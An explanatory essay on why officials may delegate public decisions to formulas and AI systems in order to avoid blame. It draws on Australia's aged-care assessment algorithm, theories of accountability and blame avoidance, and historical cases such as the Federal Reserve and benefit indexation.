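# Blame avoidance as a motive for delegating public decisions to AI systems

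## Delegation, blame and accountability in public decisions

Officials engage in blame avoidance when they try to escape or reduce blame for an outcome. One way to do this is to delegate, either by giving another person, body, rule or machine the power to make a decision or by relying on its advice. Political scientists, notably R. Kent Weaver and Christopher Hood, have studied this use of delegation in independent agencies, central banks and automatic formulas. Some researchers now see the same motive when governments adopt automated decision systems, meaning any formula, score, trained model or chatbot that makes a public decision or advises on one. Others think governments automate for ordinary reasons such as cost and consistency, and that any protection from blame is a side effect.

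A case from Australia shows how many people can have a hand in one such decision. John Wilson was almost 92 when the authorities assessed him for Support at Home, the federal programme that pays for care in older people's own homes. They placed him on Level 7, the second-highest level, worth A$58,000 a year, which was more than his family expected, the Australian broadcaster SBS reported. But an algorithm also ranked his case as low priority, and the family learned that he would have to wait ten months. For that time the state refused him help that it had accepted he needed. Behind the refusal stood:

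- The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, who answers to Parliament for the programme. The government decided to end assessors' power to override the tool in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, a Senate inquiry heard, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.
- The agency head, who is the secretary of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing and also holds the statutory post of System Governor. The department writes the manual that tells staff how to use the tool.
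- The organisations that carry out assessments for the department, under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion according to ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office. Many systems also have a vendor, a private company that builds or supplies the software. Here the department developed the tool, and a consultancy, Taylor Fry, reviewed the trial data.
- The caseworker, whose title in Australia is assessor and who enters the applicant's answers. Another official, the assessment delegate, issues the formal decision.
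- The Integrated Assessment Tool, software that turns the answers into a funding level and, through a separate algorithm, a priority category.

Formally, the delegate decides. But according to talking points from late October 2025, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, assessors must accept the tool's result for ongoing home support. The delegate cannot approve a different level either.

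### Blame, responsibility, accountability and liability

People who ask "who is to blame?" for a decision like this may be asking any of several questions, and the answers differ.

Blame is a judgement that other people make. *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) follows Hood in dividing it into the perception that a loss or harm has occurred and the perception that some person or body was responsible. Either perception can be mistaken. Wilson's daughter complained to the minister in several letters, while critics said the department blamed people lower down. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reported that the independent MP Monique Ryan said the department had "missed the point" by blaming human assessors for inappropriate results.

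Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame. Philosophers commonly hold that a person does only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. An assessor who enters accurate answers and cannot change the result lacks that control. An assessor who enters careless answers has some control, so the department's complaint about assessors may be fair in some cases. The officials and ministers who removed the override had control, so their responsibility depends on what they knew or should have known. Taylor Fry had examined 22,002 assessments from a trial that began in April 2023. It advised that a new classification system should run for a period without directly setting anyone's funding, and its review did not cover whether the tool would perform well enough to do without a human decision-maker. The department may have had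 assurance on that point from elsewhere, but it got none from this review. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the conditions for it.

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional tribunal or, less formally, the press. Bovens does not require consequences every time, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. Publishing an algorithm's code therefore does not by itself make anyone accountable, though it may help a forum that wants to ask about the algorithm.

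By this test, the Australian arrangements are uneven. When the wife of a man with motor neurone disease wrote to the System Governor asking for a review, the reply confirmed only that her letter had arrived, HelloCare (2026) reported. Applicants have a legal right to seek reconsideration within 28 days, and about 800 had done so by late March 2026, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. According to a later count in the Aged Care Guide, reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed more than half of the decisions they considered on the merits. This share does not measure the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to request a review.

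The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, asked the questions and passed judgement. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision for the tool's when its result is clinically inappropriate, and the department "noted" the recommendation. Bovens describes this as the usual position of ombudsmen, who can expose a fault and propose a remedy but must leave it to parliament to apply pressure.

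A forum also has to find the right actor. Outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, a difficulty Bovens calls "the problem of many hands" and attributes to "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, hold the person at the top to account for everything, hold every member equally accountable, or judge each official by their own contribution. Bovens thinks the last approach is the fairest, but it requires the most knowledge of what happened inside the organisation. In Wilson's case, it would mean working out how much a budget decision, a set of rules, a priority algorithm and a delegate's signature each contributed to a ten-month wait.

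Legal liability, which is narrower still, is the obligation to pay compensation or suffer a penalty because someone has broken a legal rule, or because the law assigns the loss to them regardless of fault. A delegate who issues the result that binding rules require may act lawfully even if the applicant suffers harm. A department may also have to pay when no individual in it deserves blame. The Ombudsman's finding of unreasonable administration does not by itself create an obligation to pay Wilson or anyone else.

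### How far the official relies on the machine

Reliance on a machine comes in four degrees. With no algorithm, the official weighs the case and decides. With a prediction only, the official receives an estimate, such as the chance that an applicant will enter hospital within a year, and decides what to do. A prediction with a recommendation also proposes an action, such as approving a level of support or refusing a claim. In an automatic decision, the machine's output takes effect as it stands, even if the letter carries an official's name.

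Blame depends a good deal on whether an AI system predicts a risk or recommends a decision. If it only predicts, the official handling the case must decide how much spending the risk justifies. A recommendation already includes that judgment, often as a threshold that someone else chose months before. It also protects the official, who can say that the decision followed a recommendation. An official who overrides it and turns out to be wrong has left a record of ignoring advice. If the decision is automatic, the official can instead say that there was no choice to make.

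The Australian tool has occupied two of these positions. HelloCare (2025) reported that official guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, which made them recommendations. From 1 November 2025, the result for ongoing home support became binding. The department's talking points still used the word "recommendation", so a system's label is a poor guide to how far decisions rely on it. Assessors kept the power to override results for some other services, including end-of-life care and residential care. When they do so, the software prompts them for a reason, and the department told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides as part of managing their contracts. Assessors may well hesitate to override results when their employers are monitored in this way.

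### What kind of machine it is

The word "algorithm" covers very different things. A fixed formula is a rule that people wrote in advance, such as an income limit for a benefit, and anyone with the text can redo the calculation by hand. A statistical score adds up facts about a case, using weights that analysts estimated from past cases. A trained model, produced by machine learning, also draws on past cases but may use so many adjustable numbers that its builders cannot tell from them why it gave a particular result. Chatbots run on large language models, which generate text in reply to a request. An agent is a large language model that can also take actions, such as searching a file or sending a letter.

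The Integrated Assessment Tool combines the two simplest kinds. An internal email from October 2025 describes three layers. The Aged Care Rules set out the first two. The third consists of regression equations (statistical weights), which the Rules do not specify, for factors that complicate a person's needs. The department says the tool is not artificial intelligence, and that claim is reasonable given this description.

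The tool's simplicity did not make it transparent. The official who wrote the email thought outside experts could scrutinise it because "it is not a black box model". A year later the Ombudsman called it a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. The official was referring to the structure of the calculation, and the Ombudsman to how much of it the public could see. The department published information on the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outsiders could use it to reproduce results.

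The type of technology does not determine how much officials rely on it. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to help detect fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. This technology is more complex than the Australian tool, but a caseworker reviews the claims it flags, whereas the Australian formula binds the official. Counts of automation obscure both the type of technology and the degree of reliance. According to Counsel, a British minister told Parliament that the department had deployed 58 "automations", 38 of them still active, which had handled 44.46 million claims. The total does not show how many of those claims involved a trained model, or how many a machine decided.

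### Before the event and after it

Hinterleitner and Sager divide blame avoidance by its timing, using a two-stage model. An event in an official's field becomes a public controversy with probability *p*. If it does, the official suffers consequences, such as losing office or reputation, with probability *q*. The overall chance of suffering them is *p* × *q*.

Anticipatory blame avoidance takes place before any controversy and can lower both *p* and *q*. A government lowers *p* when it writes an automatic inflation adjustment into a benefit, because ministers then make no annual decision that could attract attention. It prepares to lower *q* when it places someone else between itself and the outcome. Hinterleitner and Sager give the example of officials who must decide on early parole for potentially dangerous prisoners and rely on expert commissions to back them up. However, an official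 who has given a decision away finds it harder to claim credit when things go well. Officials also need formal authority to reassign a decision, and many lack it.

Reactive blame avoidance begins once the controversy is public, when the official can influence only *q*. The official can justify the decision, dispute the harm, launch an inquiry, demote a subordinate or blame others who took part. New delegation at this stage tends to lack credibility because its purpose is obvious.

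Evidence that officials blamed an AI system does not prove that they built it to shield themselves from blame. A minister who publicly blames an algorithm may have inherited it from a predecessor who only wanted shorter queues. Hinterleitner and Sager similarly observe that officials under attack can use existing institutional structures as well as those they created for the purpose. Researchers can also miss a real blame-avoidance motive, because if anticipatory avoidance works very well, no controversy breaks out and they have no blame-shifting to observe.

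In the aged-care case, the evidence of reactive blame-shifting is fairly good, although the blame unexpectedly moved from the machine to the people who supply its inputs. Evidence of an anticipatory motive is much thinner. The released emails and talking points about the override were written in October 2025 or later, well over a year after the budget decision, so they show how officials carried out the policy but little about why ministers chose it. The department also withheld passages under the exemptions for legal advice and internal deliberation. Showing that the government wanted protection from blame would require documents from before the decision in which someone expected complaints and saw a benefit in being distanced from them. Without such documents, researchers could compare policy fields, as Hinterleitner and Sager suggest. If officials delegate to avoid blame, such arrangements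 should be more common where the risk of blame is higher.

### Where the views part

Opinion divides most sharply over why officials delegate to machines. Rae gives administrative reasons, saying that the previous home-care scheme left about A$4 billion unspent and that restoring assessors' discretion could cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and add around five months to waiting times. *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, the Pearls and Irritations opinion article that reports these figures, calls the estimates for restoring discretion unsubstantiated. Healthed describes the use of the aged care assessment tool as "agency laundering", in which officials distance themselves from a morally serious decision by attributing it to an algorithm. Both accounts could be true of the same government, or of different people within it.

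A second disagreement is whether delegation lowers blame at all. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter calling for the return of human oversight, and the minister has had to defend the tool in public. Delegation seems not to have protected him from blame, but nobody knows how much he would have faced if assessors had turned the same people away in person.

People also disagree about whether anyone remains answerable once a machine has produced the result. The Australian delegate still signs the decision, and applicants can still ask for reconsideration. Critics reply that a signature means little when the signer could not have refused.

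The most practical disagreement is over what law can do about this. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee called in November 2026 for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. The government prefers a narrower review process for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. If delegates had a general power to override, they could no longer defend a decision by saying they had no choice. They would also bear the risk of being wrong again, and those who fear that risk may keep approving whatever the tool produces.

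## How politicians have shifted blame to agencies and central banks

The theory of blame avoidance comes from cases in which politicians handed decisions to other people rather than to automated systems. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses, real or threatened, than to gains of the same size. Suppose a tax reform gives $200 a year to each of 100,000 people in a district and takes $200 a year from each of another 100,000. If losing $200 angers people more than gaining $200 pleases them, the reform's sponsor loses votes.

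Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, added that people pay more attention to negative information than to positive. Opponents exploit both tendencies, so politicians have to expect someone to point out the losses.

### Weaver's eight strategies

The 1986 article lists eight ways in which politicians respond:

- Agenda limitation: they keep a costly choice from coming up for decision at all.
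- Redefining the issue: they look for a version of the policy that spreads the losses or makes them harder to see.
- Throwing good money after bad: they spend more so that nobody has to suffer the loss yet.
- Passing the buck: they make someone else take the costly decision.
- Finding a scapegoat: they blame someone else, such as a predecessor, for what has happened.
- Jumping on the bandwagon: they drop an unpopular position and join the winning side.
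- Circling the wagons: they share the decision among so many politicians that voters cannot single one out.
- "Stop me before I kill again": they give up the power to make choices that would be popular but that they think are bad policy.

Politicians pass the buck when they anticipate blame, and usually look for a scapegoat after blame has arisen. The same body can serve both purposes by making the decision and later taking the criticism for it. Politicians can also pass the buck to a formula, as they do with automatic inflation adjustments.

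Weaver concluded that politicians will sometimes surrender discretion even when it offers good opportunities to claim credit, because they fear blame more than they want credit. Other theories of politics have trouble explaining this behavior. Politicians who mainly wanted credit would keep every power that let them hand out benefits.

American military base closures are probably the clearest example of politicians successfully shifting blame. A base supports thousands of local jobs, and no member of Congress wants to vote to close one at home. Congress therefore let an independent commission draw up a list of closures, which took effect automatically unless Congress rejected the whole list, so members could not trade votes to save a single base. They could speak and vote against the list, knowing it would probably go through anyway.

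Weaver also cites the commission on Social Security, the federal pension programme. The commission's proposals formed the basis of a 1983 law that stabilised the programme's finances for decades. But the commission nearly failed, and everyone was under pressure to agree because the programme was within months of being unable to pay full benefits.

By the same account, far more such commissions have failed than succeeded. The Bowles–Simpson commission on the federal deficit did not get the supermajority it needed to send its proposals to Congress. President George W. Bush required members of his 2001 Social Security commission to accept five principles in advance, and Democrats then attacked the commission as stacked. Weaver concludes that commissions work best when the parties are not far apart on substance and need "a collective fig leaf" for cuts that voters will dislike. When the parties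 disagree about the goal, each party fears that the commission will choose something that party cannot block. Politicians who want to shift blame must first agree on who should receive it, which limits how often they can do so.

### Hood's division

Weaver's list mixes things politicians say with things they set up. Hood's *The Blame Game* sorts blame-avoidance strategies by what the official changes. Presentational strategies change the story. The official offers an excuse, argues that the harm was worth it, changes the subject or says nothing until the press loses interest. Agency strategies change who is responsible, through delegation, reorganisation, partnerships or contracts with private firms. "Agency" here refers to who acts, so the delegate need not be a government agency. Policy strategies change how the organisation works. Its staff may decide in groups, follow a written protocol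 instead of using their own judgement, leave the choice and its risks to the citizen, or stop offering a service that could go wrong.

Massey, a professor of politics who reviewed the book, notes that contracting out, devolved responsibilities and numerical management targets give senior policymakers "a veneer of deniability". Policymakers can then distance themselves from an accident even if their own decisions about budgets and training helped cause it.

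Britain's Prison Service shows how a minister can shift blame to an agency and how the attempt can go wrong. In 1993 the government made the service an executive agency. Its director general, Derek Lewis, ran the prisons, while the home secretary kept responsibility for policy. In January 1995, three prisoners escaped from Parkhurst, a high-security prison on the Isle of Wight. After a highly critical report on prison security that October, the home secretary, Michael Howard, dismissed Lewis and told Parliament that the failings were operational. Lewis replied that Howard had interfered in operations all along, then sued and won a settlement.

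Howard kept his post, but the dispute over whether he had threatened to overrule Lewis resurfaced in the 1997 Conservative leadership contest, when Ann Widdecombe, his former prisons minister, attacked him over Lewis's dismissal. The distinction between policy and operations had protected him from having to resign, but it did little for his reputation among colleagues who knew how he and Lewis had worked together.

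### Vague mandates and plausible deniability

Legislators can delegate without naming a scapegoat or even expecting a failure. Congress has told regulators to ensure that railway rates are "reasonable and just", or to license broadcasters in the "public interest", and left them to decide what those terms mean. In *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, Fiorina (1982) asked why Congress sets up agencies when it could write precise laws for the courts to enforce. Fiorina identified four kinds of explanation in earlier work: legislators may believe that agencies do the job better, want to escape the political and other burdens of regulating directly, hold an ideology that favours administrators, or be unsure how regulation will turn out.

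One explanation for delegation is that it lets legislators avoid blame while still claiming credit. If Congress itself caps a price, the firms that lose money know which members voted for the cap. If Congress tells an agency to keep prices fair, members can announce that they have dealt with the problem, and the agency imposes the loss some years later. Legislators benefit only if delegation removes a larger share of the blame than of the credit. If it halved both, a legislator who expected more blame than credit would still do better to do nothing.

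In an earlier book on Congress, Fiorina pointed out that representatives also earn credit by intervening when constituents have trouble with the agency and ask for help.

Fiorina did not claim to have shown that blame avoidance is why Congress delegates, and described most of the possible explanations as "mutually compatible". Legislators also delegate because they lack the time and expertise to write every rule themselves. In *Democratic Rulemaking*, de Figueiredo and Stiglitz (2015) counted 2,803 final rules from American federal agencies in 2013, against 72 public laws from Congress. Fear of blame cannot explain most of that gap, though it may explain why Congress leaves some questions open and settles others in detail.

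An obvious objection to the blame account is that voters who dislike what an agency does could blame the legislators who gave it the power. *Delegation and accountability* (Fox and Jordan, 2011) answers this objection with a formal model in which a legislator who faces election can either set policy or hand the decision to an expert bureaucrat. The legislator considers both what policy will result and how the choice will look to voters. Under some conditions, delegating gives the legislator plausible deniability. This is possible, as de Figueiredo and Stiglitz explain, because voters may not know whether a legislator delegated for a good reason, such as the agency's expertise, or for a bad one, such as corruption.

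An invented example, much simpler than the model, shows how the inference works. Suppose voters believe that 30 in every 100 legislators secretly serve an industry, and will vote out anyone who they think probably does. Voting for a law that openly favours the industry would expose those 30, because no honest legislator would vote for it. So they leave the decision to a regulator. They know that the regulator is friendly to the industry, but voters do not.

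If the subject is technical, many honest legislators will delegate it too. If 42 of the 70 honest legislators do so, along with all 30 corrupt ones, a voter who sees a legislator delegate puts the chance of corruption at 30 in 72, or about 42 per cent, and the legislator keeps the seat. If the subject is simple and only 7 honest legislators would delegate it, the chance rises to 30 in 37, or about 81 per cent, and the legislator loses the seat.

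Delegation therefore hides a politician's intentions best when honest politicians would often delegate the same decision, and when the politician knows more than voters do about what the agency will decide. It hides them much less when the agency's leanings are public knowledge or the question needs no special expertise. This is why Fox and Jordan find that voters are sometimes better off if the law restricts delegation. Because the restriction also deprives honest legislators of the expert's help, voters gain only where the deception would have harmed them more than that help would have benefited them.

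Strayhorn (2019), in *Plausible deniability*, applies a similar idea to corruption. In that model, politicians can break the rules themselves or get subordinates to do it. Some subordinates also break them on their own initiative, so voters who discover wrongdoing in a department cannot be sure whether the politician was behind it. This makes the politician's denial believable.

Voters may find it hard to assign blame even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Alexander Hamilton warned in the eighteenth century that if several people shared executive power, blame would be "shifted from one to another with so much dexterity" that the public could not tell who was at fault. de Figueiredo and Stiglitz report a survey that asked American agency officials how much influence the White House and congressional committees had over their decisions. On a scale from −4 (complete control by the committees)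 to 4 (complete control by the White House), the average answer seems to have fallen between 0 and 1. If officials see control as almost evenly divided, an ordinary voter is unlikely to work out which side to punish.

### The Federal Reserve as a scapegoat

Economists usually explain central bank independence as credible commitment, a way for governments to make a promise of low inflation believable. Edward Kane, an American economist who wrote about the politics of the Federal Reserve in the 1970s and 1980s, argued instead that Congress prefers an independent central bank because it makes a useful scapegoat. Congress created the Federal Reserve by statute and could take control of interest rates by passing another. Leaving the bank independent lets elected politicians say that their pressure worked when rates fall and attack the bank for stubbornness when rates rise. In return for taking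 the blame, the bank keeps its own budget and a good deal of freedom.

If this view is right, Congress should often threaten the Federal Reserve but rarely change its powers. The early 1980s fit that pattern. President Jimmy Carter, who had appointed Paul Volcker as chairman in 1979, publicly criticised the bank's policy during the 1980 election campaign. In 1982 the Senate Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, introduced a bill to force interest rates down, but it did not pass. However, legislators who sincerely wanted to commit to low inflation would also have left the bank alone, so this record does not show which account is right.

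The bank's legal goals may be more informative. A legislature that wanted to bind itself to low inflation could set a clear target and punish the bank for missing it. New Zealand came close to this with a 1989 law under which the government and the central bank agreed on a published inflation target and the governor could be dismissed for missing it. Loose goals would better suit a legislature that wanted a scapegoat, because it could then criticise whatever the bank did. Since 1977 American law has required the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, without ranking them. This somewhat supports Kane's view, although the wording could equally be a compromise between members who cared most about jobs and those who cared most about prices.

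The Federal Reserve may also have wanted to avoid blame for high interest rates. Until October 1979 its policy committee set a narrow range for the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. On 6 October its chairman, Paul Volcker, announced that the bank would instead concentrate on the growth of the money supply. The committee would set a path for the reserves it supplied to banks, and the interest rate would depend on how much banks bid for them. The rate averaged about 11 per cent in September 1979 and about 19 per cent in January 1981. Unemployment reached 10.8 per cent late in 1982.

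Some economists think the money targets were mainly meant to deflect blame. Frederic Mishkin, who later served as a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in a widely used textbook that controlling the money supply was probably never the real aim. Under the new procedure, nobody had to vote openly for an interest rate of 19 per cent, and officials could say that the market had set it. Mishkin's main evidence is that the Fed kept missing its targets for M1, its most closely watched measure of cash and current accounts. The Fed's defenders reply that M1 became very hard to control because the government imposed temporary limits on credit in 1980 and new kinds of bank account were drawing in savings.

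David Lindsey, Athanasios Orphanides and Robert Rasche studied the transcripts of the committee's 1979 meetings for a history published in 2005. They concluded that members had lost faith in small adjustments to interest rates and expected the new method to bring inflation down. They also found that the plan had to be politically acceptable while allowing much higher rates. Volcker later said the targets would help the committee discipline itself.

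On this evidence, political cover was probably one reason for the targets, but not the only one. The members seem to have believed in the policy and also seen that this version of it would be easier to defend. This is a more ordinary kind of blame avoidance than Mishkin's word "smokescreen" suggests.

The public was not easily persuaded that the market was responsible. Farmers drove tractors to the Federal Reserve's headquarters in protest, home builders mailed pieces of lumber to Volcker, and a congressman called for his impeachment. The committee could also easily abandon its money-supply targets because it had set them itself, and in 1982 it stopped giving M1 much weight.

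### Does it work?

Hood admitted there was little evidence on whether any of these strategies succeed. "We do not have anything approaching a systematic test", he wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Blame Game*, Times Higher Education's review of the book. Researchers have since run experiments on parts of the question.

Oliver James, Sebastian Jilke, Carolyn Petersen and Steven Van de Walle published one of the most direct tests in 2016. They asked 1,000 people online how much they blamed local politicians in England for badly maintained streets. Each person received one of four descriptions of the service, chosen at random. One left out who ran it. In the others, politicians were involved in managing it, a unit inside the council managed it, or a private firm managed it under contract.

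People who read that politicians were involved blamed them more than people who were given no information did, and more than people who read about the council unit did. Reading about the private contract did not reduce blame compared with either reading that politicians were involved or being given no information.

Delegation can therefore reduce blame, but the effect depends on the delegate, and contracting out may protect politicians less than they expect. This may be because people hold politicians responsible for choosing the contractor, or because they already distrust private firms in public services, but the experiment did not settle which. It also dealt with poor road surfaces and included no opponent to remind people that the politicians had set the budget.

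Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo (2008) asked Americans to rank seven officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and damage after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005. When respondents saw the officials' parties, they tended to blame those from the party they opposed. Information about each official's job made their judgements less partisan. Delegating a decision may therefore do little to protect a politician from blame by voters who support the other party, unless those voters also learn who was supposed to do what.

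An agency does not reliably protect a minister once a scandal is under way. In 2002 many English school-leavers complained that examiners had marked down their A-levels, the exams that decide university places, to keep results in line with earlier years. The education secretary, Estelle Morris, dismissed the head of the exam regulator that September. A month later she resigned too, saying she had not been as effective in the job as she should have been. The exam dispute was only one of her difficulties, so it is hard to say how much it contributed to her resignation, but having a separate regulator did not keep her out of the dispute.

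Blaming the delegate can also hurt politicians. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves (2022) ran survey experiments, some with invented situations and some based on real ones, in which an elected executive responded to a crisis by either accepting responsibility or shifting it to others, especially bureaucrats. Accepting blame preserved public support better, apparently because it gave people a more favourable view of the executive's character. Executives were still better off when no crisis occurred.

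This is compatible with the finding about street maintenance, because James and his colleagues informed people about who ran a service, whereas Miller and Reeves tested what happens when a politician publicly tries to escape blame. Delegation may help a politician most when journalists or officials explain it instead of the politician. Howard's case in 1995 was closer to the opposite, since he had to explain to Parliament himself which responsibilities were his and which were Lewis's.

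### Hood's defence of blame

Hood argues that blame avoidance can help establish who is responsible for what, though its critics tend to assume that the public always loses by it. An official who expects a colleague to shift blame has good reason to get duties in writing and keep a record of instructions. If the colleague does try it, the official has a motive to respond and the records to support that response. Lewis's dispute with Howard revealed a good deal about how the Home Office ran prisons that neither man would otherwise have had much reason to publish.

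This can happen only if the person blamed can reply and someone can compare the two accounts. Lewis could go to court and to the press, but a junior employee with an insecure contract often cannot. Hood accepts that blame avoidance also makes it hard to trace who is accountable, and produces organisations in which nobody seems responsible for anything.

Fear of blame has similarly mixed effects on daily work. In Massey's summary of the argument, it discourages public servants from bending rules that protect health and safety or help to expose corruption, but it also makes organisations handle risk inflexibly and unintelligently. An official who departs from the usual procedure will get little credit if the decision is right and may lose their career if it is wrong.

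## From formulas to AI: the view that machines serve as a shield

Politicians can also hand a decision to a formula, which takes effect every year without anyone having to act. The most common example is indexation, the automatic adjustment of a payment for inflation. In *Automatic Government*, Weaver (1988) studied its spread in the United States, where programmes with indexing provisions made up more than a third of the federal budget.

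Indexing took away legislators' chances to vote for popular benefit increases. Social Security pensions rose by 15, 10 and 20 per cent between 1970 and 1972, and the last increase reached pensioners about a month before an election. Yet the law that granted that increase also made later ones automatic from 1975. Weaver again attributes this largely to fear of blame. With prices rising quickly, pensioners would have been angry at any Congress that acted too late. But indexing also appealed to fiscal conservatives, including President Richard Nixon, who hoped it would stop members from outbidding one another before elections.

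### A cut that nobody votes for

Once a formula is in place, politicians can cut a benefit by changing how the formula measures inflation. In December 1996 an expert commission reported that the American consumer price index had been overstating inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. Suppose the index shows inflation of 3 per cent, and Congress adopts a corrected index that shows 1.9 per cent. A pension that starts at $1,000 a month would then grow as follows:

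| Years after retirement | Old index | Corrected index | Monthly difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,030 | $1,019 | $11 (1%) |
| 10 | $1,344 | $1,207 | $137 (10%) |
| 20 | $1,806 | $1,457 | $349 (19%) |

Few members of Congress would vote for a bill to take 19 per cent from the pensions of people in their eighties, but the corrected index would have the same effect without such a vote. Pensions would still rise every year, and members could say that they had only fixed a statistical error. Brookings' *The Politics of Immaculate Conception* (1997) described this as a way to reduce the deficit in which "spending is cut without Congress taking the blame". The article put the cuts at about 12 per cent after 10 years and 25 per cent after 20, somewhat more than simple compounding gives, and estimated that the government would save $150 billion a year by the tenth year.

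If the commission was right, pensions had been rising faster than the cost of living, and the change would only have stopped that. The Brookings article accepted some of the correction. But 0.6 of the 1.1 percentage points depended on how much the quality of goods had improved, and the article found little evidence for such an exact figure.

Congress did not adopt the full correction. When President Barack Obama proposed a slower-growing index for pensions in his 2014 budget, Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* called it a flashpoint of debate, and he dropped the idea a year later. In 2017 Congress moved income tax brackets to a slower-growing index, which gradually raises taxes, and far fewer people noticed. A technical change seems to hide a loss only when no organised group is watching for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Automatic Cost of Living Adjustments* also raises the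 possibility that indexation may make later cuts harder, because people come to see the yearly increase as guaranteed.

### Automatic budget cuts

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 used a formula to control the whole federal deficit. Congress set yearly limits that fell from about $172 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If forecasts put the deficit more than $10 billion above the limit, automatic cuts would follow, half from defence and half from other programmes. Social Security and several programmes for the poor were exempt. Within each half the cuts were largely uniform, so nobody had to choose between a national park and a public health laboratory. The first round, in March 1986, cut the defence programmes it covered by 4.9 per cent and the non-defence programmes it covered by 4.3 per cent.

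Supporters made a credible-commitment argument, that the threatened cuts were so unpleasant that Congress and the president would agree on a budget to avoid them. The Act also gave members a way to deflect blame, because they had voted for a balanced budget and not for any particular cut.

Someone still had to certify the figures, and Congress gave this job to the comptroller general, who heads its audit office. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar*, because an official whom Congress could remove was exercising executive power. A revised Act gave the job to the president's budget office and postponed the balanced budget to 1993. Politicians also learned to meet the limits on paper by using optimistic forecasts and moving a military payday into another financial year. By 1990 the formula required cuts of around a third in the programmes it covered, and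 Congress replaced it. This power to repeal a formula makes it hard for politicians to claim that the formula leaves them no choice.

### Why distrusted officials rely on calculation

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that civil servants also take refuge in formulas. "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", he wrote. He found that strict rules of calculation spread mainly among officials whom powerful outsiders distrusted, rather than among the most confident experts.

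His best-known example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs, and at first the Corps had considerable freedom in estimating both. When railways, electricity companies and rival agencies began to challenge its figures, federal agencies negotiated increasingly detailed rules about what to count. French state engineers, who came from elite schools and had secure positions, also calculated costs and benefits but kept more room for judgement.

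These officials wanted decisions that could withstand attack, and they needed that protection for sound decisions as much as for bad ones. Unlike Weaver's politicians, they were not necessarily hiding an unpopular choice.

### The case that AI continues the pattern

Some critics think that governments now use software, including AI, in the same way. Izdebski writes in *Automated (Un)accountability* (2022) that computer systems seem to serve officials "as an excuse to wash their hands".

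AI may shield officials from blame better than older formulas do. A risk score looks neutral, although people chose the data behind it, the outcome it predicts and the threshold for action. How the model produces the score may also be hard to inspect. A critic can attack a particular term in a written formula, but someone who suspects that a trained model is unfair usually needs records of many cases to show it, and each applicant sees only their own.

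Using a vendor further distances a department from blame, because the department can refer questions to the company, which can reply that the code is a trade secret or that it built what the department ordered. A model also cannot defend itself the way Derek Lewis did when Michael Howard blamed him for the Parkhurst escape. The vendor could defend its model, but it would risk losing a customer. An editorial on England's 2020 exam grades in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) complained that the people who specify an algorithm "can deftly divert responsibility to the machine".

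Ordinary automation may make blame avoidance harder to detect, much as honest delegation does in Fox and Jordan's model. If most departments buy software to save money, a minister who buys it to avoid blame will look like the others.

### The judge and the high score

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may receive a score estimating the defendant's risk of reoffending. In *Artificial Intelligence and Law* (2019), law professor Harry Surden gives the example of a report that puts the risk at 80.2 per cent. He fears that judges will defer to the number's "aura of mechanical infallibility". Even if the model is accurate, about two in ten such defendants would not reoffend.

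The risk of blame strengthens the concern that judges will defer to risk scores. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high score and the defendant commits a crime, the file will show that the judge overrode a warning. But if the judge detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody can observe the mistake. Overriding a high score is therefore riskier for the judge than following it, even if the judge knows the score is less precise than it looks.

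This effect is separate from anything the judge learns from the score, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that detaining a defendant brings the judge 5 units of trouble, such as complaints about a crowded jail, and that a release followed by a crime brings 10 units of blame. A judge who puts the chance of a crime at 40 per cent expects 4 units of blame from release, which is less than the trouble of detention, and so releases the defendant. If a high score on file raises the blame to 15 units, the expected blame rises to 6, and the judge detains the same defendant even though their estimate of the danger is unchanged.

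A low score can have the opposite effect and make officials more lenient, because it gives them cover for a bad release. A judge who puts the chance of a bad release at 60 per cent expects 6 units of blame from a release and would detain the defendant. If a low score reduces the blame for a bad release to 7 units, the expected blame falls to 4.2 and the judge releases the defendant.

### Where the comparison breaks down

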